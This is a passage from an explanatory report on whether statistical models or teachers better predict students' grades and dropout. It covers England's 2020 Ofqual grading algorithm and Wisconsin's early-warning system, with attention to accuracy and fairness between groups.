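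Suppose the band for a B runs from 0.2 to 1.0 and everything above 1.0 is an A, which was the top grade in 2008. A student whose estimated position is 0.8 has a 42% chance of an A, a 31% chance of a B and a 27% chance of a C or lower. The model predicts an A because that is the most likely grade, but she has a 58% chance of getting a lower one. So a model can overpredict some students' grades even if its probabilities are correct and nobody is trying to encourage the students.

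The second method was a random forest of 2,000 decision trees for each subject. Each tree was trained on a different random sample of students, with only eight randomly chosen inputs available at each branch. The forest's prediction was the grade that the most trees predicted. This method can find combinations of GCSE results that together help predict the grade, without anyone specifying them in advance.

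The extra flexibility made almost no difference. Ordered probit predicted the right total for 27% of students and the random forest for 26%, though the researchers expect the random forest to perform better on a new year's students. The table compares the ordered probit results with Wyness's figures for teachers. The middle row shows the teachers' figures with every predicted total lowered by one grade, for example from AAB to ABB.

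| | Too high | Right | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers, 2013–15 applicants | 75% | 16% | 9% |
| The same predictions, one grade lower in total | 53% | 23% | 25% |
| Model, 2008 students | 44% | 27% | 29% |

This crude correction closes more than half of the gap between the teachers and the model. Much of the model's advantage therefore seems to come from its less optimistic predictions, and a university could get a similar benefit by lowering teachers' predictions.

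The model also produced more than three times as many forecasts that were too low. This would matter less if every school used the model, because universities could lower their offers to match. But if only some schools switched, their students would look weaker than equally good students whose teachers still predicted generously.

The two groups of students differed in ways that could favour either side. The model's predictions used five pass grades, while the later teachers had six because exam boards had introduced the A*. But the model's predictions covered everyone who took A-levels, including many weaker students who never applied to university and whose grades are harder to predict. The model got slightly less than half of single grades right, which is no better than the teachers in Everett and Papageorgiou's study. Those teachers were predicting for the 2009 admissions round, only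 a year after the model's students sat their exams.

Teachers also had more recent information than the model, which had only GCSE results, usually two years old. They knew how students had done in class and in mock exams, and Wyness says they often based predictions on AS-levels, exams students then took halfway through the course. A model with the same recent marks might beat teachers more clearly, but teachers might also predict more accurately if they aimed for the most likely grade.

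Adding personal information, including gender, ethnicity, socio-economic status and school type, didn't make the model more accurate. It still predicted the right total for 27% of students. Fitting a separate adjustment for each school made very little difference, and adding test results from age 11 raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points for state-school students. These inputs could still have changed which students got wrong forecasts, because errors can move from one group to another without changing the overall share of correct forecasts.

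The model predicted A-level results more accurately when students had taken a GCSE in the same subject. Among students with AAB or better, it got 55% of totals right overall and 62% for those who had taken a related GCSE for each of three A-levels. Psychology and law, which students often first take at A-level, were harder to predict.

### High achievers at state schools

The model's forecasts were less accurate for high achievers at non-selective state schools than for high achievers elsewhere. Among students who got AAB or better, the forecast was at least two grades too low for 23% of those at non-selective state schools and 11% of those at private or grammar schools (state schools that select by exam). For a student who got AAA, that could mean a forecast of ABB. Within state schools, high achievers of low socio-economic status were 12 percentage points more likely than those of high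 status to get a forecast that was too low.

The researchers think these students' progress between GCSE and A-level is "noisier", meaning their results vary more. Macmillan explains in Vinter (2020), *Predicting A-level grades accurately 'near-impossible task'*, that straight-A students at private and grammar schools are more likely to keep getting As. If so, a teacher who underpredicts a poor high achiever may simply have a harder prediction to make.

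This is a good reason not to treat every underprediction as bias, but the results don't show that state-school students are less predictable in general. Among students with middling or low A-level results, forecasts were right or within one grade more often for those at non-selective state schools. Among students who got less than CCC, the model overpredicted 77% at grammar schools and 65% at private schools, compared with 56% at non-selective state schools.

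Any imperfect forecast tends to produce this pattern at both ends when one group has a higher average. Extra noise in state-school careers may add to the underprediction of high achievers, but it can't easily explain why the model did better for weaker state-school students. Corver makes a similar argument about teachers in Times Higher Education's *Axeing predicted grades 'may hinder, not help' widening access*. He says teachers underpredict disadvantaged top performers more often because more disadvantaged students have low predictions to begin with.

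*Grade expectations* also raises the possibility, suggested earlier by Murphy and Wyness, that able students from poor families work harder in response to a predicted grade than those from rich families do. The poorer students' results would then rise further above what anyone could have forecast from their GCSEs. The students in the model's data had also received teachers' predictions, so the model's results can't rule this out.

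The model doesn't seem to treat these students more fairly than teachers do. Teachers' predictions were too low for 21% of applicants with AAB or better, while the model's were too low for 29% of students with those results. The model's 12-point gap between school types also looks larger than the 6.5 points Wyness found between private and ordinary state schools. The comparison is rough, because her figure counts underpredictions of any size and allows for other differences between students. But teachers' general optimism probably prevents many underpredictions for high achievers at state schools, because a teacher would have to underestimate a student badly before a generous prediction fell below her result.

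The evidence from England supports only part of the claim that models make smaller or more equal errors than teachers. The model's forecasts were right more often by the strictest measure, but its errors don't appear to have been more equal. In Vinter's report, Wyness says, "We definitely don't think teacher predictions should be replaced by computer predictions". She and her co-authors want universities to admit students after their results are known.

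### Teachers and models predicting dropout

Jim Soland compared teachers' predictions with a statistical model's for the same students, using an American national survey that followed teenagers from 1988 to 2000. *Is "Moneyball" the next big thing in education?* (2014) summarises his findings. Tenth-grade teachers correctly predicted whether a student would drop out of high school 89% of the time, and the model did so 88% of the time.

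The teachers and the model made different errors. Teachers more often wrongly predicted that Black and Latino students would fail to graduate. The model also predicted more dropout in these groups, but its mistakes were more evenly divided between wrongly predicting dropout and wrongly predicting graduation. When these mistakes balance, the number of predicted dropouts matches the actual number. The teachers were therefore too pessimistic about these groups as a whole, and the model was less so.

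This is some of the best evidence that a model could reduce bias, although balanced mistakes don't guarantee equal false-alarm rates.

The nearly identical accuracy figures are also less informative than they seem. If 10% of students drop out, someone who predicts that everybody will graduate is right 90% of the time but identifies nobody who needs help. Bowers and Zhou (2019), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Area Under the Curve (AUC)*, criticise the field for neglecting this problem. They recommend a measure that counts both the dropouts a model correctly flags and the graduates it wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. They cite an earlier review of 110 published warning signs for dropout, most of which were not much better than a coin toss.

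The model had a clearer advantage in predicting who would go to college. Bowers and Zhou quote Soland's conclusion that the model was more accurate than teachers and stayed accurate for students teachers were unsure or disagreed about. This suggests a limited role for a model as a second opinion when teachers are unsure, which could benefit a school without requiring it to override confident teachers.

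Teachers' opinions can also improve a model. In a later study of 9,601 students from the same survey, Soland searched thousands of possible inputs for the ones that best predicted who would enrol in college and stay for a semester. He kept only a few, including teachers' views of how ready a student was, socio-economic status, academic readiness and the student's own plans. The model was almost 90% accurate, though Bowers and Zhou distrust this kind of figure.

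Soland's students left school in the 1990s. Schools now have more complete electronic records, and teachers may judge minority students differently than they did then, so either teachers or models could predict more accurately in a similar test today.

### Could better AI or more data help?

A child's writing may contain information that isn't reflected in grades. Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics*, used essays by British children born in one week of 1958. They wrote about 250 words at age 11 on the theme "Imagine you are 25". Wolfram used an OpenAI language model to turn each essay into a list of 1,536 numbers, added several hundred measures of vocabulary, readability and errors, and trained a combination of machine-learning models on this data. He then repeated the training with teachers' ratings of the children, and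 again with scores based on the children's DNA.

The table shows how well each source predicted outcomes for children whose data the models had not seen. The figures are R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains. A forecast with an R² of 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone, and one with an R² of 1 is perfect.

| Information used | Cognitive ability at 11 | Highest education by 33 |
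|---|---|---|
| Teachers' ratings | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Essay | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| DNA | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0.38 |

One short essay predicted results almost as well as ratings from a teacher who had taught the child. For maths ability at 16, teachers' ratings did somewhat better, with an R² of 0.62 against 0.55. Combining the two sources gave better predictions than either alone, so they contained partly different information.

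The teachers in this study rated things like general knowledge, number work and behaviour, and a model estimated how those ratings related to later education. The teachers made no forecasts themselves, so Wolfram's results show that their knowledge is useful, not how well they would use it to make predictions. The overall figures also don't show whether the essays led to more mistakes for poorer children.

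The best forecast of education had an R² of 0.38, which means its typical error was only about a fifth smaller than the error from predicting the average for everyone. Wolfram also tried numbers from a newer GPT-4 model, and the accuracy hardly changed. Current AI models are much stronger than either, but they would still have to forecast 22 years of a person's life from what that person wrote at 11.

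An earlier project, the Fragile Families Challenge, found similar limits. According to Wolfram, 160 research groups used nearly 13,000 survey variables about American children to predict several outcomes at age 15. The best forecasts explained about 20% of the variation in school grades and about 5% of the variation in "grit", or perseverance. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, says the teams made very similar errors. It concludes that some people are intrinsically hard to predict and that changing the algorithm won't solve this.

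The similar errors are good evidence that the algorithms weren't the main problem. They are weaker evidence that the people themselves were unpredictable, because every team had the same data. In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) argue that any claim about unpredictability depends on the information available, and that nobody can know when all the avoidable error has gone. Wolfram's results give their argument some support. A model using only family background explained about 19% of the variation in education, while essays, teachers' ratings and DNA together explained twice as much.

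But more information often does little to improve predictions. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) reports a median R² of 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the models did no better than predicting the average. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026), 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child within three years, with only moderate success. A simulation of conception and pregnancy showed that chance alone limits how accurate such predictions can be.

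Exam grades are much easier to predict than most life events. The correlation of 0.8 between primary-school results and GCSE maths corresponds to an R² of 0.64, but still leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained.

Studies in schools and universities suggest that new kinds of data add little once good data on marks is available. The US Institute of Education Sciences describes models that identified students who weren't ready for college-level English. Models using academic measures alone were 86.3% accurate, and adding surveys of students' social and emotional skills and their experience of school raised this by less than half a percentage point. *Incremental Predictive Value of LLM Tutoring Interactions for Student Performance* (Dong and Buchakjian-Tweedy, 2026) used 16,851 exchanges between students and an AI tutor on a university course to predict assignment scores. The best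 model was wrong by 3.02 points on average, compared with 3.14 for predicting the median score for everyone, a difference that could be due to chance. However, 91% of the students scored above 90, so there was little variation to predict.

AI could instead supply more frequent marks by grading classwork that teachers have no time to assess. Corsi and colleagues found that no single model or prompt agreed best with human markers at all three universities they studied. A forecasting system that relied on such marks would therefore need testing in each place that used it.

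The most promising addition to A-level prediction models is probably a recent test score in the same subject, which teachers had but the 2008 model did not. If teachers mark that test knowing whose work it is, their bias may affect the model's predictions. Schools could reduce this risk by removing names from mock exams and exchanging scripts with another school for marking.

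## The 2020 exam algorithm as a test case

In 2020, students in England received both a teacher's grade and a model's grade in the same subjects, which allows the direct comparison that the A-level studies lack. The government had cancelled the summer exams because of the pandemic, so Ofqual needed another way to award grades. The records show how the two sets of grades differed and who gained when the government switched from one to the other, though nobody can know which grade was closer to what a particular student would have achieved.

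### How the algorithm worked

Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each student would most likely have got, and for a ranking of the students within each grade. It expected the grades to be generous but trusted the rankings more, because research suggests that teachers are better at comparing students than at predicting their results. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes how the regulator produced A-level grades from this information.

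1. Take the school's record. For each subject, Ofqual calculated what share of the school's students had achieved each grade or better from 2017 to 2019.
2. Find the national pattern. Ofqual sorted students into ten bands by their average GCSE grade and calculated how often each band achieved each A-level grade. In its example subject, 36.1% of the top band got an A*, compared with 0.5% of the fifth band.
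3. Adjust the record. If this year's students had better GCSEs than the school's earlier students, Ofqual raised the share of high grades it expected from the school. If they had worse GCSEs, it lowered the share.
4. Give out the grades by rank. If the school was due three A*s, its three highest-ranked students got them.
5. Adjust the grade boundaries nationally, so that overall results stayed close to a national forecast.

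For each grade, the adjustment in step 3 was

expected share = *c* + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

where *c* is the share of the school's past students who got that grade or better. The national pattern gives *q*, the share expected from this year's students' GCSEs, and *p*, the share expected from the past students' GCSEs. The remaining term, *r*, is the proportion of students whose GCSE records Ofqual could find. In Ofqual's example, the expected share of A*s was 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2), or 7.9%, which gave three A*s to a class of 35. The same calculation expected 96.9% of the class to pass, so the student ranked last failed.

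In a large class, Ofqual replaced the teacher's grades with the results of this calculation and kept only the teacher's ranking of students. The method could therefore correct for a school that graded everyone generously, but if a teacher ranked some students unfairly low, that bias carried through to their results. Cassagneau-Francis and colleagues later used these rankings to look for such bias.

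### A strong student at a weak school

Suppose 20 students at a school take a subject. Of the 60 who took it there in the previous three years, six got a B and nobody did better. All 60 were in the fifth GCSE band, as are 19 of this year's students. The other student is in the top band, and her teacher ranks her first and gives her an A*.

Her GCSEs raise the class's expected share of A*s from 0.5% to 2.3%. The school's past share is zero, so adding the difference of 1.8 percentage points gives 1.8%, or about a third of a student, which rounds down to zero. The expected share of grades A and above rises by 3.6 percentage points, or about 0.7 of a student, which rounds up to one, so she gets an A. Students in her GCSE band had a 36% chance of an A* nationally, but at this school she has no chance of one unless the national grade boundaries move a long way in the last step.

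If her GCSEs had been no better than her classmates', the algorithm would have made no adjustment and she would have got a B, even if she had improved enormously since and was far ahead of the class. And if her teacher had ranked a classmate above her, that classmate would have received the A that her GCSEs had made available.

### The exception for small classes

A few past results say little about what a school's next students will do, so Ofqual relied more on teachers' grades in small classes. It measured size by the harmonic mean of the number of students this year and the total in the earlier years:

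*H* = 2 / (1/*n*ₙₒw + 1/*n*ₚₐₛₜ)

If *H* was below 5, the teachers' grades stood. If it was above 15, the model alone set the distribution of grades. Between 5 and 15, Ofqual combined the two. A school with three students in a subject every year had an *H* of 4.5 and kept its teachers' grades. With eight students a year, *H* was 12 and the teachers' grades had a weight of 30%. With ten or more, the teachers' grades had no weight.

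Ofqual knew that this would favour small classes, because teachers' grades were likely to be generous. It considered lowering everyone else's grades to keep national results fixed, but decided that this would be worse for students in large classes, so it let results rise.

### Whose grades fell

The model lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 A-level grades that teachers had submitted, usually by one grade. It raised 2.2% and left 58.7% unchanged. Teachers had given an A or A* in 37.7% of cases, and the model reduced this to 27.6%. In 2019, 25.2% of exam results were an A or A*. Almost all the teachers whom Ofqual interviewed had pictured how a student would do on a good day. That may be a reasonable guess for one student, but in a normal year some students have a bad day.

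Subjects with many small classes did best. Latin results at grade A and above were 19.7 percentage points higher than the national forecast, and German results were 15.8 points higher. In psychology, where most classes are large, the difference was 0.5 points. The effect on different types of school was also uneven, as these shares of A-level grades at A or above show:

| Type of school | 2018 exams | 2019 exams | 2020 model |
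|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 45.8% | 43.9% | 48.6% |
| Selective state | 37.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% |
| Academy | 24.9% | 23.6% | 25.3% |
| Comprehensive | 21.3% | 19.8% | 21.8% |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 21.6% | 20.5% | 20.8% |

Private schools tend to have smaller classes, so the exception probably explains much of their gain. But comprehensives gained almost as much relative to their 2019 results, with both rising by about a tenth. The colleges, which often teach large classes, gained almost nothing.

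Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, says that private-school students were more likely to receive higher grades than their teachers had given them, but very few students at any school did. Private schools' advantage was mainly that their results rose more from the previous year, which can happen when a model simply leaves more of the teachers' generous grades unchanged.

### Wrong for individuals, unequal between groups

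Critics complained that the algorithm gave many individuals the wrong grade. They also complained that it treated some groups worse than others, which is a separate claim that needs different evidence.

Ofqual tested the method's accuracy by applying it to 2019, a year for which it already had the exam results. Among schools with at least ten students in a subject, more than 90% of forecasts were within one grade of the actual result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. This test is generous because it assumes that schools rank their students correctly and allows an error of one grade, which can be enough for a student to lose a university place.

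Ofqual also pointed out that the algorithm was about as likely to produce exactly the right grade as an ordinary examiner's marking is to lead to the same grade as a senior examiner's. But marking errors can affect any student, whereas the algorithm's errors were concentrated on students who were unusual for their school. The algorithm underpredicted high achievers at lower-scoring schools, as usually happens to high achievers in a lower-scoring group.

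Ofqual tested for unequal treatment by comparing each group's results under the model with that group's exam results in 2018 and 2019. The table shows some of the shares at grade A or above across 30 A-level subjects.

| Group | 2018 exams | 2019 exams | 2020 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 26.2% | 25.5% | 26.5% |
| Boys | 24.9% | 23.4% | 23.6% |
| Black students | 17.3% | 16.4% | 17.7% |
| White students | 25.7% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
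| Eligible for free school meals | 18.6% | 18.1% | 18.0% |
| Not eligible | 25.3% | 24.2% | 25.1% |
| Special educational needs, no formal statement | 23.4% | 23.4% | 22.0% |
| No special educational needs | 25.1% | 23.9% | 24.8% |

Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias, and for most groups this seems right. The gap between students eligible for free school meals and other students widened by a percentage point from 2019, but the eligible students also had slightly weaker GCSEs than the year before. The result is less reassuring for students with special educational needs but no formal statement of support. Their GCSEs were no worse, but their share of top grades fell by 1.4 percentage points while other students' share rose. Ofqual described the drop as very small.

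The comparison could detect only new inequality. Ofqual designed the model to reproduce schools' past results, so the old gaps between groups would largely persist and the model would still pass. Ofqual also checked students with high GCSE attainment separately and found that their share of top grades rose slightly whatever their socio-economic status. But sorting students by their GCSEs can't identify those who had improved most since taking them, whom the method was most likely to underrate.

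The algorithm's best-documented unequal treatment was between students in large classes and those in small ones. Evidence that it introduced new bias by ethnicity or income is weak. The way it calculated grades implies that it harmed exceptional students at low-scoring schools, though nobody can count how many.

### What changed when teachers' grades came back

In August 2020 the government abandoned the model's grades after the protests. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that students received the higher of their teacher's grade and the model's. Because the model had raised so few grades, nearly all students received their teacher's grade.

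This removed the limit that a school's record had placed on its best students, but it did not make schools equal. Ofqual's later evaluation found that teachers' grades averaged about half a grade higher than exam results in earlier years. Private schools still gained slightly more than other schools, sixth-form colleges gained somewhat less at A-level, and small classes did marginally better. Students at schools in the most deprived areas caught up a little, perhaps because their grades had more room to rise. These differences were tiny. Apart from earlier attainment, all student and school characteristics together explained less than 1% of the variation in A-level grades.

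Anders, Macmillan and colleagues (2021) reached a less reassuring conclusion from a survey: pupils with graduate parents appeared to have benefited unfairly from teachers' grades. The two findings may be compatible, because Ofqual measured family background by free school meals and neighbourhood deprivation, which are better at identifying poor families than educated ones.

### A model as the yardstick for teachers

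There were no exam results for 2020, so Louis Magowan of the London School of Economics estimated them in *Centre assessment grades in 2020*. He trained six models on about two million GCSE grades from 2018 and 2019. The inputs included primary-school results, subject, type of school, gender, ethnicity, neighbourhood deprivation and special educational needs. The most accurate model, which combined many decision trees, had a typical error of 1.36 grades on GCSE results outside its training data. He used it to predict what 115,910 pupils would have scored in 2020, and subtracted each pupil's predicted total from the total their teachers had awarded.

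Teachers gave every group higher grades than the model predicted. The gain was usually three to four grade points in total across at least eight GCSEs. Pupils from the most deprived neighbourhoods gained 4.3 points and those from the least deprived gained 3.2. Girls gained 3.9 and boys 3.5. Pupils with special educational needs gained 3.1, compared with 3.7 for others. White and Chinese pupils both gained about 3.8 points, Black pupils 3.6 and Asian pupils 3.4. None of these differences is more than about a seventh of a grade per subject.

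The differences were larger for combinations of characteristics. White pupils from the most deprived neighbourhoods with low earlier attainment gained 5.2 points, while Asian pupils from the least deprived neighbourhoods with very high attainment gained 1.4. That gap is nearly half a grade per subject over eight GCSEs. Magowan argues that studies that look at one characteristic at a time can miss this kind of bias.

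That is possible, but some of the increase would appear without any bias. Splitting pupils into more groups makes each group smaller and its average less certain, so the gap between the highest and lowest averages grows by chance. Pupils who would have got mostly 9s, the top GCSE grade, also had little room to gain. Magowan replies that deprived pupils gained more even among those with very high attainment. But the better-off pupils in that band also had higher forecasts, so they still had less room to gain.

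Magowan judged teachers by a model in the year that the public rejected Ofqual's, but his model had a much easier task because he used it for group averages, not individual results. An error of 1.36 grades would be unacceptable in a student's final result. If a pupil's errors all ran in the same direction, eight forecasts could be wrong by 11 points in total. In an average over 10,000 pupils, errors of that size leave an uncertainty of only about 0.1 points. For a group of 100, the smallest that Magowan could report, the uncertainty would be about 1.1 points, which is as large as the difference between the richest and poorest neighbourhoods.

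A more serious problem is that the model used as the benchmark took pupils' backgrounds into account, so it predicted that poorer pupils would score lower in exams than richer ones with the same primary-school results, as they usually do. Compared with those predictions, a teacher who gave two such pupils the same grade would appear to favour the poorer one. Whether that is bias depends on why poorer pupils usually fall behind, and on whether the teacher had seen this pupil fall behind. Magowan acknowledges that exams may also be biased, and that they partly measure skill at taking exams.

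Opposite biases in different subjects can also offset each other in his totals. Burn and colleagues found gains in maths and losses in English for ethnic minority pupils, which would partly cancel out in a sum over all subjects. The model is therefore a reasonable way to estimate how teachers' grades shifted large groups relative to exams, but a poor way to decide whether a teacher was unfair to a particular pupil.

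### Judging students by their school

In correspondence published by Schools Week (2021), a critic warned before the results came out that Ofqual's method would judge students on their schools' past attainment and "not on individual merit", which became the central objection to it. In the same letter, the critic pointed out that the method would work against improving schools.

Stinson gives a philosophical version of this objection, arguing that a rule can be harmless for one task and discriminatory for another even with accurate data, whereas many AI researchers say that algorithms are unfair only when their data are. School boards in the Toronto area once assigned online pupils to classes in alphabetical order, then ran short of teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons, even though the list of names was accurate.

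Stinson counts the A-level grades as another case in which the algorithm itself was at fault. The argument fits Ofqual's method well. A school's past results are good evidence of how many As its students will get, but much weaker evidence of whether a particular student deserves one, and that student can't change them.

Ofqual's method relied on other people's results, as every statistical forecast does. But in a model that predicts A-levels from GCSEs, a student's own GCSEs change her own forecast. Under Ofqual's method, they changed the forecast for her class, and her own work could only improve her rank. However good that work was, it could not raise her grade above the best one available to her school.

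Ofqual's better defence was that teachers' grades also depend on which school a student attends. Schools had no common grading standard in 2020, so a student with a strict teacher could lose a university place to an equally good student with a generous one. Dropping the algorithm therefore still left grades partly to luck, but teachers' grades at least did not systematically hold back the strongest students at schools with weak results.

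The International Baccalaureate also used schools' past data to set its 2020 grades, combining it with coursework marks and teachers' predictions. That August, Norway's data-protection authority gave notice that it intended to order the organisation to correct the grades, arguing that grades based on a school's history were unfair and did not accurately reflect the individual's attainment. In 2026 the organisation used schools' past results again, but as a recommendation that teachers could exceed if they had evidence.

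Ireland removed schools' past results from its model in September 2020, shortly before students received their grades, but continued to standardise teachers' estimates. A school's weak record therefore no longer counted against an outstanding student. The change disadvantaged schools with consistently excellent results, because their teachers' high estimates may have been accurate but the model no longer had the record to support them.

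## Whether early-warning systems help the students they flag

A risk score from an early-warning system changes nothing until somebody at the school acts on it, whereas a grade takes effect as soon as an exam board issues it, as students in England found in 2020. An early-warning system can therefore fail because it flags the wrong students, staff ignore the scores, or the help they offer doesn't work. Researchers often judge these systems only by how well they flag students, which is the easiest part to measure.

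### From attendance rules to risk scores

Early-warning systems spread through American schools after 2007, when studies in Chicago and Philadelphia showed that ordinary records of attendance, behaviour and coursework could identify students at high risk of dropping out. Educators call these the ABC indicators. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that 52% of respondents to a federal survey had some version of such a system by 2014–15.

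The simplest systems apply fixed rules. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* describes some that Wisconsin used alongside its machine-learned score. A student who missed 12 days or fewer in the previous year was a low attendance risk, and one who missed more than 20 was a high risk. Three days of suspension or more than one change of school also counted as high risk. A counsellor can immediately see why a rule flagged a student and what to ask her about. But the attendance rule treats 21 absences the same way whatever the student's grades.

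Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which began in 2012, used a learned model to combine more than 40 inputs into an estimate of each student's chance of graduating within four years of starting high school. The inputs included test scores, attendance, suspensions and school moves. They also included race, gender, family income and facts about the school, such as its size.

The state retrained the models every year on the five most recent year groups whose graduation results it knew. Those results take years to arrive, so the eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on students who were in eighth grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16. If a school had changed how readily it suspended students since then, the model's weights would still have reflected the old policy.

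Schools saw a score from 0 to 100 and one of three labels for each student. The cut-off was 78.5, and nearly every score had a margin of error of about 3 points. Students were "high risk" if the whole range within that margin fell below the cut-off, "low risk" if it all fell above, and "moderate" otherwise. About 11% of students got the high-risk label and 6% the moderate one.

### How well Wisconsin's scores sorted students

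Perdomo and colleagues checked the eighth-grade scores of about 215,000 students against their later graduation records. Given one student who graduated on time and one who didn't, DEWS rated the second as the higher risk 80% of the time. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and just under 70% of high-risk students. For 1,000 typical students, those percentages work out roughly as follows:

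| Label | Students | Graduated on time | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 110 | 77 | 33 |
| Moderate risk | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Low risk | 830 | 805 | 25 |

Students labelled high risk were more than four times as likely as the average student not to graduate on time. But about seven in ten of them graduated on time, and more than a third of all students who graduated late or not at all had been labelled low risk.

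The state told schools that a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar students in the past had graduated on time. That was misleading, because the scores consistently understated students' chances of graduating, most of all for white students. Of white students with scores of about 35, 80% graduated, as did 80% of non-white students with scores of about 60. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore reach a white student before a non-white student with the same risk. Students from low-income families and students with disabilities were at a similar disadvantage.

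The Markup (2023), an American news site that investigates technology, made a seemingly opposite complaint, that DEWS raised false alarms about Black and Hispanic students more often than about white students. As with the college models in Virginia, both complaints can be right because graduation rates differ so much by race. In 2019–20, over 94% of white students in Wisconsin graduated on time, compared with 75% of Black students. Which problem is more serious depends on whether flagged students get tutoring or the flag only lowers their teachers' expectations.

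It is unclear how often schools actually reached white students first. Counsellors mostly compare students within their own school, and most of Wisconsin's Black and Hispanic students attend school in large urban districts, so the problem would arise mainly in racially mixed schools. Perdomo and colleagues don't claim that DEWS widened the graduation gap, but they think developers should correct such differences when they train a model. The Wisconsin models already used race as an input, so their developers had the information needed to do this.

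The label may also hurt students who learn about it. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Mia Townsend, who had attended schools on Milwaukee's north side, was taken aback that an algorithm used race to predict students' futures. She thought labels like "high risk" made people feel inferior, and that the state should use the information to improve conditions in the affected areas. Her account is good evidence that the label can offend, but not of how often teachers treated flagged students differently.

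### Students on either side of the cut-off

In a statement quoted by PBS Wisconsin, the Wisconsin department defended DEWS as a way to direct support to students who might need it and so change their outcomes. If it worked, a high-risk label should have made a student more likely to graduate. Comparing all labelled students with all unlabelled students would not test this, because the labelled students were at higher risk to begin with.

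Perdomo and colleagues instead compared students very close to the cut-off. A student whose score plus margin of error came to 78.4 was almost identical to one at 78.6, but the first was "high risk" and the second "moderate". A sudden jump in graduation between them would probably be an effect of the label. To measure the jump, the researchers fitted a line on each side of the cut-off:

chance of graduating = *a* + *τ* × *L* + *b* × *d* + *c* × *L* × *d*

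Here *d* is the student's distance from the cut-off, and *L* is 1 for students below it and 0 for the others. The terms with *d* allow graduation to rise smoothly with the score, at a different rate on each side. The remaining gap between the two lines at the cut-off is *τ*.

The high-risk label appeared to raise the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points. The estimate is based on 1,888 students within one point of the cut-off, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.0 to 11.6 points. Being labelled moderate rather than low risk appeared to add 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. In the published version, Perdomo and colleagues (2025) again concluded that DEWS may have helped but that they couldn't rule out its having no effect.

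The researchers found an improvement that could easily be due to chance, so The Markup was a little too negative in reporting that they had expected an improvement and hadn't found one. If it was real, the improvement was worth having, because five points is about the difference between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation. With about 65,000 students in each year group, some 340 more would graduate on time each year if every high-risk student gained 4.8 points.

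The same interval is also some evidence against serious harm from stigma. If the label had discouraged students or lowered teachers' expectations enough to cut the graduation rate by much more than two percentage points, the researchers would probably have detected it. However, this applies only to students near the cut-off, who were the least at risk of those labelled. The label may have affected students with a score of 30 very differently.

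It is also hard to tell whether staff ignored the scores or tried to help and failed. The researchers restricted this analysis to districts that logged in at least once a year, about two-thirds of the total. But staff could download every score in one login, and schools did not have to act on them. The department advised schools to deal with high-risk students first, but the kind of help, such as counselling or tutoring, varied from school to school. Some students labelled moderate-risk probably got help too, in which case comparing the two labels would understate the whole system's effect.

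The uncertain benefit could also weaken the legal case for using race. Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, told The Markup that governments may use race only narrowly and for a compelling purpose. Preventing dropout sounds like a compelling purpose, but it is a much weaker defence for a system that doesn't prevent dropout.

### What randomised trials found

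A trial that randomly assigns schools to a system can test the whole system, including whether staff use it. A trial that Faria and colleagues reported in 2017 covered 73 schools in three Midwestern states, with roughly 38,000 students in total. About half the schools adopted an early-warning system. According to Perdomo and colleagues' summary, chronic absence was slightly lower in those schools after a year, but the system had no effect on suspensions or on the share of students with low average grades. Schools also had considerable trouble implementing the system.

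Mac Iver and colleagues ran a similar two-year trial in 41 schools and published similar conclusions in 2019. The programme they tested was for ninth-graders, who would normally finish high school after the trial ended. Lower absence might later lead to more graduations, but neither trial lasted long enough to show this. Balfanz and Byrnes reviewed the evidence on these systems the same year and called it "promising but not fully confirmed".

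The first trial was less precise than its number of students suggests. Students in the same school share its staff, timetable and problems, so the precision of a trial that assigns whole schools depends heavily on how many schools take part. With 73 schools, the first trial could easily miss a modest effect on grades. Attendance may also improve sooner than grades, because a school can phone home on the day a student is absent, while a student who is behind in maths may need months of teaching.

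### Sending help to schools instead of individuals

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data about each student and another only on facts about the school and district, such as school size, average maths scores and local income. They used about 160,000 students for training and tested both models on 40,000 others.

Each model then picked out the 11% of students it rated most at risk. Of the students chosen with individual data, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those chosen with only school and district data. The second group was only slightly less at risk, although its model had no information about any student's own marks, absences or behaviour.

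This works because Wisconsin's schools are so unequal. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of all students who leave without a diploma. In those five schools, more than two-thirds of students are Black or Hispanic, and over 90% qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. The researchers warn that the result may not hold in a place like New York City, where students may be distributed across schools differently.

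They conclude that help would raise graduation as much if the state chose students by school as if it chose them individually. If tutoring added five percentage points to each student's chance of graduating, tutoring 1,000 students would lead to 50 more graduates either way. This requires only that few of those students were almost certain to graduate anyway.

The argument depends on tutoring being equally useful to everyone chosen. If tutoring instead enabled one in eight of the students who wouldn't otherwise have graduated to do so, it would produce about 49 extra graduates among those chosen individually and 40 among those chosen by school. Choosing students by individual score would then be worthwhile. On the other hand, the students chosen by school had better attendance (91% against 88%) and better test scores, so they may be closer to graduating and respond more to the same help.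 The Wisconsin data can't settle this, because the researchers didn't know what help students received.

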